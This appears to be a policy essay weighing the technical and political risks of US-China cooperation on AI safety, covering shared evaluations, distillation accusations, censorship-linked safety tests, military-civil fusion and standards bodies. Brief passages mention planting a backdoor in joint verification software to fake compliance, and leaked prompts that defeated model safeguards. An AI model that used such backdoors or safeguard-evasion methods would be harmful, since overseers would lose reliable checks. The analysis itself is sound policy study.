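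Sceptics and supporters should therefore be able to agree that a published definition of an incident, named staff on both sides and a successful practice alert would all be evidence that the talks have produced something usable. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, in Miami.

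## What joint technical work can give away

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected American and Chinese officials to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models. Such exchanges can leave one side worse off, and in April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues examined how that might happen. Universities and companies already had general rules for working with foreign partners, such as checking a collaborator's identity and military links, but few dealt with the particular problems of AI safety research.

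### Four things that can go wrong

Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Safety researchers took up the method because people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write rules for it. But RLHF also turned models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Capability gains like this are a by-product of safety work, and a dangerous enough one may be a reason not to do the research at all, even without a partner.

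The country in the lead also has to worry that joint work will narrow the gap by helping its rival more than itself. This can happen without a new discovery if one side explains something the other did not know. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" significantly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers use such tricks, known as elicitation, to find out the most that a model can do. A trick that brings out a model's full ability in a test usually does so in a product too, so testers who explain their elicitation methods may be giving away an improvement.

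Joint work can also expose secrets about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak. The choice of questions in tests for biological weapons can also show which steps a government's experts consider difficult.

Finally, a collaborator may act in bad faith. If two countries write software together to check that both are keeping an AI agreement, one of them could plant a backdoor, a hidden way into the system that only it knows about, and use it to fake compliance. A collaborator could also use computing power that its partner lent for safety experiments for something harmful.

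Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that these four risks are the only ones, and they do not say how much capability gain is too much. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the US should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a common scale for safety and capability. RLHF would be a hard case under this rule because it made models so much more useful.

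### Four kinds of work compared

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical work for these risks. Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including standards. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests and the methods behind them.

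| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a hostile partner an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

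Verification gives away relatively little because it usually confirms what a system's owner has already said. A verifier who checks a developer's claim that a particular dataset went into a model learns only whether the claim is true, whereas an investigator who asks what data went into the model may discover things the developer wanted to hide. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries observe each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution.

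In practice, verification can reveal more than that. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees its security systems, and engineers who design a checking device may need to know how the chips work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which cites the paper, treats such leaks as a central obstacle to many forms of verification. The two views are compatible because developing a method is safer than using it on a rival's equipment. Two laboratories can write the checking software in public, try it on models that anyone can download, and pay outsiders to look for backdoors.

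Protocols have the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two countries could agree on how developers should protect a model's trained parameters from theft without describing their own security. The remaining danger is that a country will use the process to favour its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese actors have pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then enforced those standards on foreign companies in China. They consider this the exception and think that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

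Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety experiments could also train a harmful model, although each country would be more likely to notice the other doing this on shared machines than on separate ones. Joint evaluations are riskier because they can reveal techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, as well as the specialist knowledge needed for tests in dangerous fields. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability to check whether each change has brought the model closer to it.

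But the differences between the ratings are small. None is worse than moderate, and evaluations are only half a step worse than verification on three of the risks and level with it on the fourth. The ratings also rest on expert judgement rather than measurement. Each area covers so much that the choice of project probably matters more than the choice of area. For example, a public test of whether a model gives biased answers and a secret test of whether it helps with pathogens are both evaluations, and Britain's Inspect software and a shared supercomputer are both infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues say that their ranking is no reason to avoid the two harder areas.

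They also chose not to assess the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their ratings cover only the risks. Agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident carries almost no risk, but it will achieve little if neither government reports its incidents. Comparing biological tests is riskier, but it might show that one country's laboratories have overlooked a danger. The ratings favour the definition because it is safer, but they don't measure which project is more worth doing.

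Later work takes a more favourable view of evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of "areas of mutual interest", where sharing has little downside even for competitors. It counts some risk evaluations among these areas, along with verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk thresholds (the test results at which a developer has to act). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including Bucknall and researchers from Shanghai AI Lab. The document contains no new evidence on how much evaluations give away, but it describes better tests for dangerous capabilities as possibly critical within several months. This urgency may explain the change.

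### A worked example: tests for biological weapons

Suppose a European safety institute and a Chinese state-backed laboratory both test whether AI models would help someone make a biological weapon. To find out whether their tests catch the same dangerous models, they could share the tests' format, questions or results.

They would already have some methods in common. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) includes models' scores on WMDP-Biology, a public set of questions that measures hazardous knowledge indirectly, through topics such as reverse genetics and the engineering of viral vectors.

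The two institutions could start by describing their tests without showing any questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for this. It draws on consultation with 23 experts and lists what a public report on a chemical or biological test should contain, including the number and type of questions, the grading method, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and how human experts performed on the same test. Because the template is designed for public reports, filling it in for a foreign laboratory should give away very little.

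Even this modest exchange could be useful, because the two tests may measure different things. One institution might count how often a model refuses a dangerous request, while the other measures how much the model could help if it answered. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models' refusals were a poor guide to the risk of the protein sequences they generated. An institution that only counts refusals could therefore pass a model that the other would fail, and the completed templates would make the difference between the tests obvious.

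Two entries in the template need more care. In one, testers state which threat the test is meant to detect and what score would rule it out. An institute that relies on secret intelligence would have to fill this in vaguely. In the other, testers explain how they got the model to perform at its best, and a full answer could help the other side improve its own models. If discussing these points directly seems too risky, Sheehan suggests moving the conversation to broader approaches to testing.

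**Sharing the questions** is a much bigger step. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical bottlenecks they face remains confidential, to prevent misuse. A set of questions can reveal some of this evidence. If a test has 200 questions about ten stages of making a weapon, and 90 of them concern a single stage, the recipient can guess even without the answers that the institute's advisers expect most attackers to fail there. With the answers, the recipient may also learn how to get past the difficulty.

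China has many virologists, so its government may learn little from the questions. A leak is probably the greater danger, since every additional copy could reach someone without that expertise. The test would also become much less useful if developers trained models on the questions, which is why Scale keeps DualChem private. The institute could avoid most of these problems by sharing only questions based on published knowledge, but tests like that are already public.

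How much a shared test result reveals depends on the model and the level of detail. An overall score for an open-weight model reveals almost nothing if the test is public, because the recipient could run it too. A rival could use the same score for an unreleased model to judge how far its developer has got. Results for each question show which steps the best models still cannot help with. A record of the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards is more dangerous still, because an attacker could learn from it how to defeat them too.

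In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) argued that test results and the other safety information governments need overlap very little with AI companies' trade secrets. If so, sharing test results should expose fewer trade secrets than companies fear. But Toner was arguing for transparency within the US, and thought that findings on subjects such as biological weapons were best disclosed directly to the US government, so the testimony offers little support for sharing those findings with the Chinese government.

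None of these exchanges gives either side access to the other's systems, so they offer little opportunity for sabotage. That changes if the two institutions test a model together. Testers often want a version without safeguards, because refusals make it harder to measure the model's knowledge, but that is also the version a hostile partner would most want.

The institutions could compare their secret tests without sharing them. Each would run its own test on the same ten open-weight models, and they would exchange only the rankings. If the rankings differed sharply, at least one test would be missing something or measuring something else. Agreement would be harder to interpret. More capable models tend to do better on almost any test, so the rankings might match even if the two tests had nothing else in common.

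Cryptography may eventually allow more joint work without exposing sensitive information. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a developer could use one to prove that a private model took a specified test and got a stated score, without revealing its parameters or training data. The proof could not show that the model has no dangerous abilities, and large biological models would still require substantial computing power. SecureDNA already applies a similar idea when it compares orders for synthetic DNA with a database of dangerous sequences, without revealing either to the other side.

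The Singapore Consensus describes another option, a "double-blind" arrangement in which testers cannot see a model's parameters and its developers cannot see which tests are run. Its contributors think secure arrangements of this kind are possible, but much of the engineering remains to be done. For now, the format and the rankings are the best things to share, and they might give the two institutions most of the information they want.

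### What China can get without cooperation

The harm from joint work also depends on what the Chinese side could get without it, and much of the relevant material is public. Researchers published the basic methods of RLHF and step-by-step prompting years ago, and anyone can use Inspect, WMDP-Biology or the STREAM template. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors.

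Chinese developers are also close behind the leaders. The Singapore Consensus reports that open-weight models trail the best models by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. Joint work that improved capabilities would therefore often give a Chinese laboratory something it would have had within a year anyway. A lead of several months can still matter a great deal, especially in cyberattacks, but such a short lead limits how much a single technique is worth.

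American companies and officials say that Chinese developers also use a shortcut called distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese firms distilling American models to build competing products, against the terms of service.

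The accusations have grown steadily. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI complained to a US House committee about "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", as quoted by Mahmood, a witness before the same committee. Anthropic, which published the most detailed figures, says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

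In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six companies of large-scale distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that copying is the "critical core" of their development. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

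There is strong evidence of large-scale copying. Three competing American companies reported it separately, and Toner, who had no product to protect, also called the evidence strong. The claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI development is much less certain. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how much the Chinese companies gained from their efforts. Billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions of words in a leading model's training data, but a small amount of good data late in training can change a model considerably.

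Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after the original R1, so it could only have contributed to later versions. In April, five months before the advisory, Toner had judged from public information that copying was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Toner pointed to their own innovation and to other leaks, such as staff changing employers and ordinary theft. In January 2026, for example, a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips.

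The copying will probably continue for some time. The US government has promised to counter it, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that its plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

This weakens the fear that engagement will lead to capability gains. A company that can collect millions of answers from the best American models has little to gain from a workshop on test formats. But Toner notes that the private know-how behind a model's design and training often comes down to a few sentences, and that researchers can carry it in their heads. An expert who mentions an unpublished training method over lunch could give away more than a year of formal meetings would, so participants need to agree beforehand on what they will not discuss.

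Copying is an even weaker excuse for exposing government secrets. Someone who questions an American chatbot can learn what information the model can provide and, with persistence, how to get round some of its safeguards, but the answers will not include a government's unpublished test questions or its view of where attackers fail. In the biological example, China's existing access to American models makes sharing elicitation methods less of a concern but hardly changes the case for keeping the test questions secret.

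Outsiders can also learn from joint work, so a comparison that counts only what they give away would be incomplete. Sheehan thinks that future advances in testing and safety may well come from China, whose researchers have been inventive with much less computing power.

### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Another way to choose a subject is to look for one on which the two countries already think alike. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such subjects in policy documents. Siddiqui was also a lead author of the paper on the four risks.

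In April 2024 researchers collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the US, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. They read each one in its original language and labelled every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, which gave them 430 passages. They then rated the overlap on each topic as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but had important differences, and weak if most of it differed.

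| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; registration; watermarks on AI-generated content |
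| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

China and the United States agree most on ordinary product safety, rather than on the severe risks that motivate most engagement. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was mixed. The two countries' documents overlapped quite strongly on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but a later draft of one Chinese standard dropped its reference to chemical and biological weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested models on hazardous chemicals but listed them under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American documents focused instead on whether a model made a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone.

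Both papers favour work on standards. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend talks on technical standards for reliability and adversarial testing, limited to commercial products and excluding national security. Bucknall and colleagues would count this as work on protocols, which they rate as the safest area. Both papers also favour work on identifying AI-generated content.

The two papers seem to disagree about evaluations. Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security, while Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as harder to cooperate on. But governments can discuss which dangers to test for, and what result should stop a release, without sharing any test questions. Bucknall and colleagues also treat setting such thresholds as a protocol, so the two papers mostly agree if the talks cover what to test rather than how.

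Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between documents is a limited guide to what is worth discussing. Two of them rated each overlap separately and resolved their differences through discussion, but they did not calculate how often the people labelling the passages agreed. Their American evidence is also dated. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and the analysis relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the two countries' AI policies are now further apart than at any time in the past decade.

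Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* identifies the safety of the most advanced AI as the one area for cooperation that remains from the Biden years, but the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues collected are out of date. The American half predates the accusations of copying that the American agencies published on 8 September 2026, and Bessent's announcement 12 days later that the US had proposed the incident channel to China. The Chinese half was collected more than a year before Shanghai AI Lab published its biological tests. Anyone who repeated the study now would probably find more Chinese material on severe risks, and would have to replace much of the American half.

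## Political harms of engagement

Engagement can do harm even if no technical secrets are leaked. A public meeting with foreigners may make the Chinese government look more careful about AI than it is. Joint safety work may help its censors or its army, and shared committees may give it more say over international rules. Participants can also be harmed. In the United States and Britain, legislators and security analysts raise most of these objections, while human rights groups have supplied much of the evidence on surveillance.

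### Credit without commitment

When a foreign institute appears beside a Chinese one, the audience may conclude that both governments take AI safety equally seriously. The Chinese government gets the credit immediately, without its AI developers changing their practices. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Beijing gains diplomatically in the rest of the world even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive".

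CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its AISI, fits this description well. Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China abroad. It did not test models and placed no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. They added in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, that the network had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. It was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", although many observers had expected a body that would test Chinese models when the Party called for an AI safety supervision system in 2024.

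Company promises have also been weak. AI developers from several countries made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, but AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them a year later. DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 but not the slightly stronger version of July 2025. Broken promises are not unique to China, however, since compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere.

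Chinese institutions use foreign attention for publicity. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI, and two Chinese experts joined by video. A week later Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which employs one of them, publicised the event in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). This is ordinary university publicity, and an American institute would have done the same.

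A less innocent case is *Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023), in which Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry, summarised an American article. The Americans had written that Washington was wrong about China's role in standards, but not because the Communist Party was trustworthy in this field, and they added that "it isn't". The newspaper's version of that passage keeps the criticism of Washington but omits the remark about the Party.

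Nobody has measured how much standing Beijing gains from such events, and one institute's contribution must be tiny now that the American and Chinese presidents discuss AI in person. Some of the credit also goes to Chinese experts who want stricter rules and can use it at home. Wong and Fedasiuk still want the United States to take part in multilateral talks on AI rules and shape them, because its absence would leave the credit to Beijing.

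The objection is strongest when an outsider praises China's commitment to safety without asking what Chinese developers now have to do. It is much weaker against an institute that attends a conference but says publicly that CnAISDA tests nothing.

### The invitation to Bletchley

British politicians disagreed over whether China should attend the first AI Safety Summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had invited China. Relations were already tense because the public had just learned of the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. In October 2023, Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work with its allies instead.

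In a speech that month, Sunak said a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. He acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude China and that inviting it had not been the easy choice.

In the end the British government divided the summit, and the Chinese delegation attended only the first day. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments he considered like-minded, and they agreed with leading companies on a role for governments in testing new models.

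Truss was right about how Beijing uses AI, but the declaration did not make surveillance or censorship easier. Britain gave China recognition in return for its signature on a non-binding text. That trade looks reasonable in hindsight, since the summit also helped Chinese experts argue for an institution of their own. It would have been harder to defend if the Chinese delegation had also joined the talks on testing.

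### When a safety test is also a censorship test

AI safety work in China includes content control, which means testing or filtering AI outputs for whether they are politically acceptable to the Chinese authorities. Wong and Fedasiuk write that Chinese rules have so far treated the safety of models "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". One of their examples is a safety benchmark from the industry ministry's think tank, with a section on "sensitive politics" that covers territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies.

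FlagEval, the testing platform of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), shows that one set of tests can cover both kinds of safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reproduces the documentation for FlagEval's "safety and values" tests as it stood in 2024. The tests cover 17 categories, and the table lists five that a foreign institute would recognise and five that it would not.

| Familiar to an outside institute | Unfamiliar |
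|---|---|
| **Cyber security:** refuse instructions that endanger computer systems | **National image:** avoid negative comments and "groundless accusations" about the country |
| **Crimes and illegal activities:** handle requests about violence, theft or fraud properly | **Political security:** do not slander the Party or its leaders |
| **Physical harm:** avoid text that causes physical or mental harm | **Ideological security:** do not undermine the guiding position of Marxism |
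| **Privacy and property:** do not disclose identity or bank account numbers | **Homeland security:** avoid content that threatens national unity or maritime rights |
| **Unfairness and discrimination:** avoid biased answers | **Economic security:** do not attack the socialist market economy |

Social security and cultural security also belong on the right. The first requires answers on controversial topics to agree with "socialist core values", and the second protects the "national spirit". The other five categories deal with morals. Family virtues, for example, include gender equality and thrifty household management. An outside institute would probably find most of this harmless but think it doesn't belong in a safety test.

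A joint project could leave out the categories on the right. That would avoid the most embarrassing problem, a shared score that no outside institute should endorse. If FlagEval gave all 17 categories equal weight, the seven political ones would make up 41 percent of the total, and a model could raise its safety score by refusing to discuss Taiwan.

Even the familiar categories can include political speech. FlagEval's definition of cyber security includes "information content security", which in China can cover such speech. The crime category depends on what Chinese law treats as a crime, which includes inciting subversion of state power. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* also notes that the platform had no tests for whether a model could cause harm on its own or escape human control, so it lacked much of what a foreign institute would most want to compare.

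**Safety research is much harder to separate from censorship by its methods than by its questions.** To build a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, engineers can collect several thousand requests, label each one as acceptable or dangerous, and train a small model to tell them apart. They then rephrase the dangerous requests in slang, in code or as fiction, see which ones get through, and train the filter again. Only the collection and labelling depend on the subject, so a censor could replace the chemistry questions with questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and use the rest of the procedure unchanged.

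It is less clear how much a foreign partner would add. Chinese companies must control political content before they can offer a chatbot to the public, so they have had strong reasons to learn to do it well, and researchers everywhere publish filtering methods. But a partner who helped build an unusually robust filter would still make a real contribution to censorship.

Some safety tests are of little use to a censor, who wants to control what a model says. These tests measure what a model can do, such as copy itself to another computer or carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. An outside institute that wants to avoid helping with content control should therefore favor these tests over work on refusals and filters.

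Tests of ability are also the ones that may reveal testers' elicitation methods to a rival. An institute that cares about both dangers has to look for tests of ability that are already public. Some exist, but few of the most informative tests are public.

### A clean partner in a connected system

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian research, companies and staff available to the armed forces and moving military technology into the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to direct it. A separate 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work.

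Suppose a European institute teaches a Chinese university group a method for making AI systems more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The group has no military contracts and uses the method only on delivery robots. A year later, a doctoral student from the group takes a job at a military university, or the science ministry, which paid for the project, passes the report to a defence laboratory. Nobody in the group has deceived the Europeans, and a background check on the group would have found no problems.

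CnAISDA has a military connection through one of its members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations. According to Singer and colleagues, one arm of the centre offers testing services to the military industry and helps to develop products of "military-civilian innovation". An outsider who sends a document to the whole network therefore also sends it to the centre, though this link does not make Tsinghua's AI experts military researchers. Some other candidate partners have closer military ties, especially Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen.

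American legislators press this objection hardest. In September 2025 Republicans on the House select committee on China published a study of research that the Pentagon helped fund. They counted more than 1,400 papers with Chinese partners over two years, and said that more than half involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry. The papers covered many fields besides AI, and co-authorship does not prove that the Chinese army used the results. But the count shows that American universities and funders often failed to stop such collaborations, or did not try.

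Surveillance raises a similar problem. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police in Xinjiang used and found that officers were entering personal details into a system that flagged people for investigation, sometimes for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. A method for spotting dangerous chatbot users could become part of such a system, whatever its inventors intended.

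Despite China's fusion policy, secrecy rules and rival bureaucracies still impede exchange between its military and civilian sectors. Beijing needed a national strategy partly because the two were poorly connected. American AI companies also sell to the Pentagon, so a Chinese institute could raise the same objection to them. But a Chinese laboratory that depends on state funding has far less freedom to refuse military work than an American company, which can turn down a contract and argue about it in court and in the press.

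What the Chinese army would do with the result also matters. More reliable AI could make a Chinese drone a better weapon, but also less likely to attack the wrong ship and start a war. The Americans accepted a similar tradeoff when they shared the design of locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviets, though the locks did not make Soviet warheads more accurate. For methods that improve military performance, outsiders should assume that the army can get whatever its civilian partner has, and share only what they would be willing to publish.

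### China's conduct in standards bodies

International standards are specifications that let products from different makers work together or meet the same level of quality. A country that writes them can favour its own companies' patents and, in AI, its own idea of a safe answer. Critics fear that working with Chinese institutions on standards will help Beijing do this.

China's presence in international standards bodies has grown. It is now the most active participant in the two largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). More than 100 Chinese experts are registered in their joint committee on AI, according to *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026) by SESEC, a European standards expert's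 office in China.

Numbers like these are weak evidence of influence. The Australian researchers at the centre attributed China's rise mainly to its growing economy and output of new technology. They found no sign that China had yet captured or distorted either body, but thought it could later. ITIF (2023), a Washington technology policy think tank, criticised American security officials for treating a rising count of Chinese proposals as proof of growing power.

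The best evidence on Chinese behaviour in standards-setting comes from Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*. They read 15 submissions to a 2021 government inquiry from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. Only one submission described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more mentioned that the concern existed. American standards professionals told them privately that manipulation was "the exception rather than the rule".

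There have been abuses. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had been ordered, against the rules, to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise called their conclusion tentative because associations may keep quiet for fear of losing business in China.

They also explain why cheating seldom works. Most of the important standards bodies require broad agreement, which no single country can force, and companies can ignore a bad standard because most standards are voluntary. The main exception is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where governments are the members. Chinese firms have made dozens of weak proposals there, often to collect a subsidy for each one. Leaked documents showed ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring, according to the South China Morning Post's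 *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

This evidence is reassuring about standards in general but less so about AI standards. The American submissions predate ChatGPT, and the European Union sometimes writes standards into its laws, so companies can no longer ignore them. Chinese experts at a 2026 meeting on AI standards concluded that standards had become critical for access to overseas markets (SESEC, 2026), which gives them good reason to put more effort into AI standards than they put into standards for shipping containers.

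Refusing to sit on committees with Chinese experts would not solve the problem, because exported equipment also spreads standards. A country that buys Huawei's networks tends to adopt what works with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Beijing has historically relied more on such exports than on diplomacy. The American and European professionals whom Sheehan and Feldgoise consulted thought that expelling China would probably destroy the international system. An outside expert who reads every Chinese draft closely is a better protection than staying off the committees.

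### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026. The 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, although its founding agreement invokes the UN Charter and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

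Membership had reached 38 by mid-August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). The organization's stated aims, which are not duties, are to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction" (China Daily, 2026, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*). The practical attractions are easier to see. At the conference that followed, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

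It is unclear whether WAICO will write rules, but if it does, Beijing's idea of "digital sovereignty" will probably shape them. A Chinese position paper that Stanciuc quotes declares that all countries have the right to choose their own path in developing digital technology. Small countries may welcome this principle as protection against American pressure, but a government could also cite it to reject foreign questions about censorship or about an unsafe model inside its borders.

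An outside institute that sent an observer to WAICO in Shanghai would give the organisation some recognition and learn something about its plans. Joining would be a bigger commitment, because the institute's government would then share responsibility for whatever WAICO adopts.

### Beijing's answer: exclusion is political too

Chinese officials reply that excluding China is a political act, whatever safety reasons others give. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo. *From solo to symphony* (2026), in the state magazine China Today, contrasts his speech with a world "drifting toward technological fragmentation". Guterres made a similar case at the conference. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

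Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the Sanders panel that the first thing to change was "the inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China (Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026)).

The American government has given this answer some support. Stanciuc reports that it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camps. A country that receives such a letter will find it hard to believe that exclusion is only about safety.

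But inclusion is also political, and China does not practise it consistently. When Beijing accused Washington of closing off standards-setting, ITIF called the charge of hypocrisy fair but noted that China routinely closes many of its own committees to foreigners. Accepting China's right to take part in discussions also does not settle what other countries should agree to do with it. Britain could accept that China belongs at a summit on AI risks and still refuse to help test a filter for political speech.

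### The people who take part

The Sanders panel also shows that a single event can expose its host to political attacks. Before the panel, Bessent accused the senator of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to asking Hugo Chávez for economic advice (Domino Theory). Fox News stressed that Xue chaired a committee backed by the science ministry. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News, a news aggregator.

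Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). By October Bessent was himself promoting an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). Bessent had objected to foreigners advising on American regulation, not to talks between governments, so he was not quite contradicting himself. But the episode does suggest that the same contact is much safer for a cabinet member than for a critic of the government's AI policy.

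Xue does have ties to the state, as the critics said. Those ties also made Xue worth inviting, because a scholar without them could not have passed anything on to the government in Beijing.

A few days of hostile headlines can do more damage to a young researcher than to a senator. Under the China Initiative, which began in 2018, the US Justice Department investigated academics suspected of hiding links to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in 2022 and acknowledged that the programme had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese origin. Researchers with Chinese family or colleagues have the most to fear from engagement, although they are often the best placed to make it work.

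Chinese participants risk harsher treatment from their government. In 2023 China expanded its anti-espionage law to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests", without defining those terms. An expert who tells a foreign colleague how a Chinese laboratory tests its models cannot be sure that this is legal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

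Well-connected figures such as Xue, or the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, probably have enough standing to speak to foreigners safely, but their junior colleagues may not. Direct evidence of this risk to AI safety researchers is scarce, because anyone whom officials had quietly told to stop talking to foreigners would be unlikely to announce it. An outsider who presses a Chinese researcher for a candid opinion in public may be asking them to take a much larger risk than it seems.

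### Depth and publicity

Some of these harms need only a photograph, while others grow as the parties do more together.

| Harm | After one public meeting | After years of joint technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Credit without commitment | Most of the harm is already done | Somewhat more, if China can cite joint results as proof of safety |
| Help with censorship | None | Grows with every shared method for filtering or refusals |
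| Military and surveillance use | Almost none | Grows with the usefulness of the methods and the movement of staff |
| Influence over rules | A little recognition for the host | Grows if the parties draft standards together |
| Harm to participants | Can be severe at once, especially for a well-known critic | Adds more contacts that a suspicious official may ask about |

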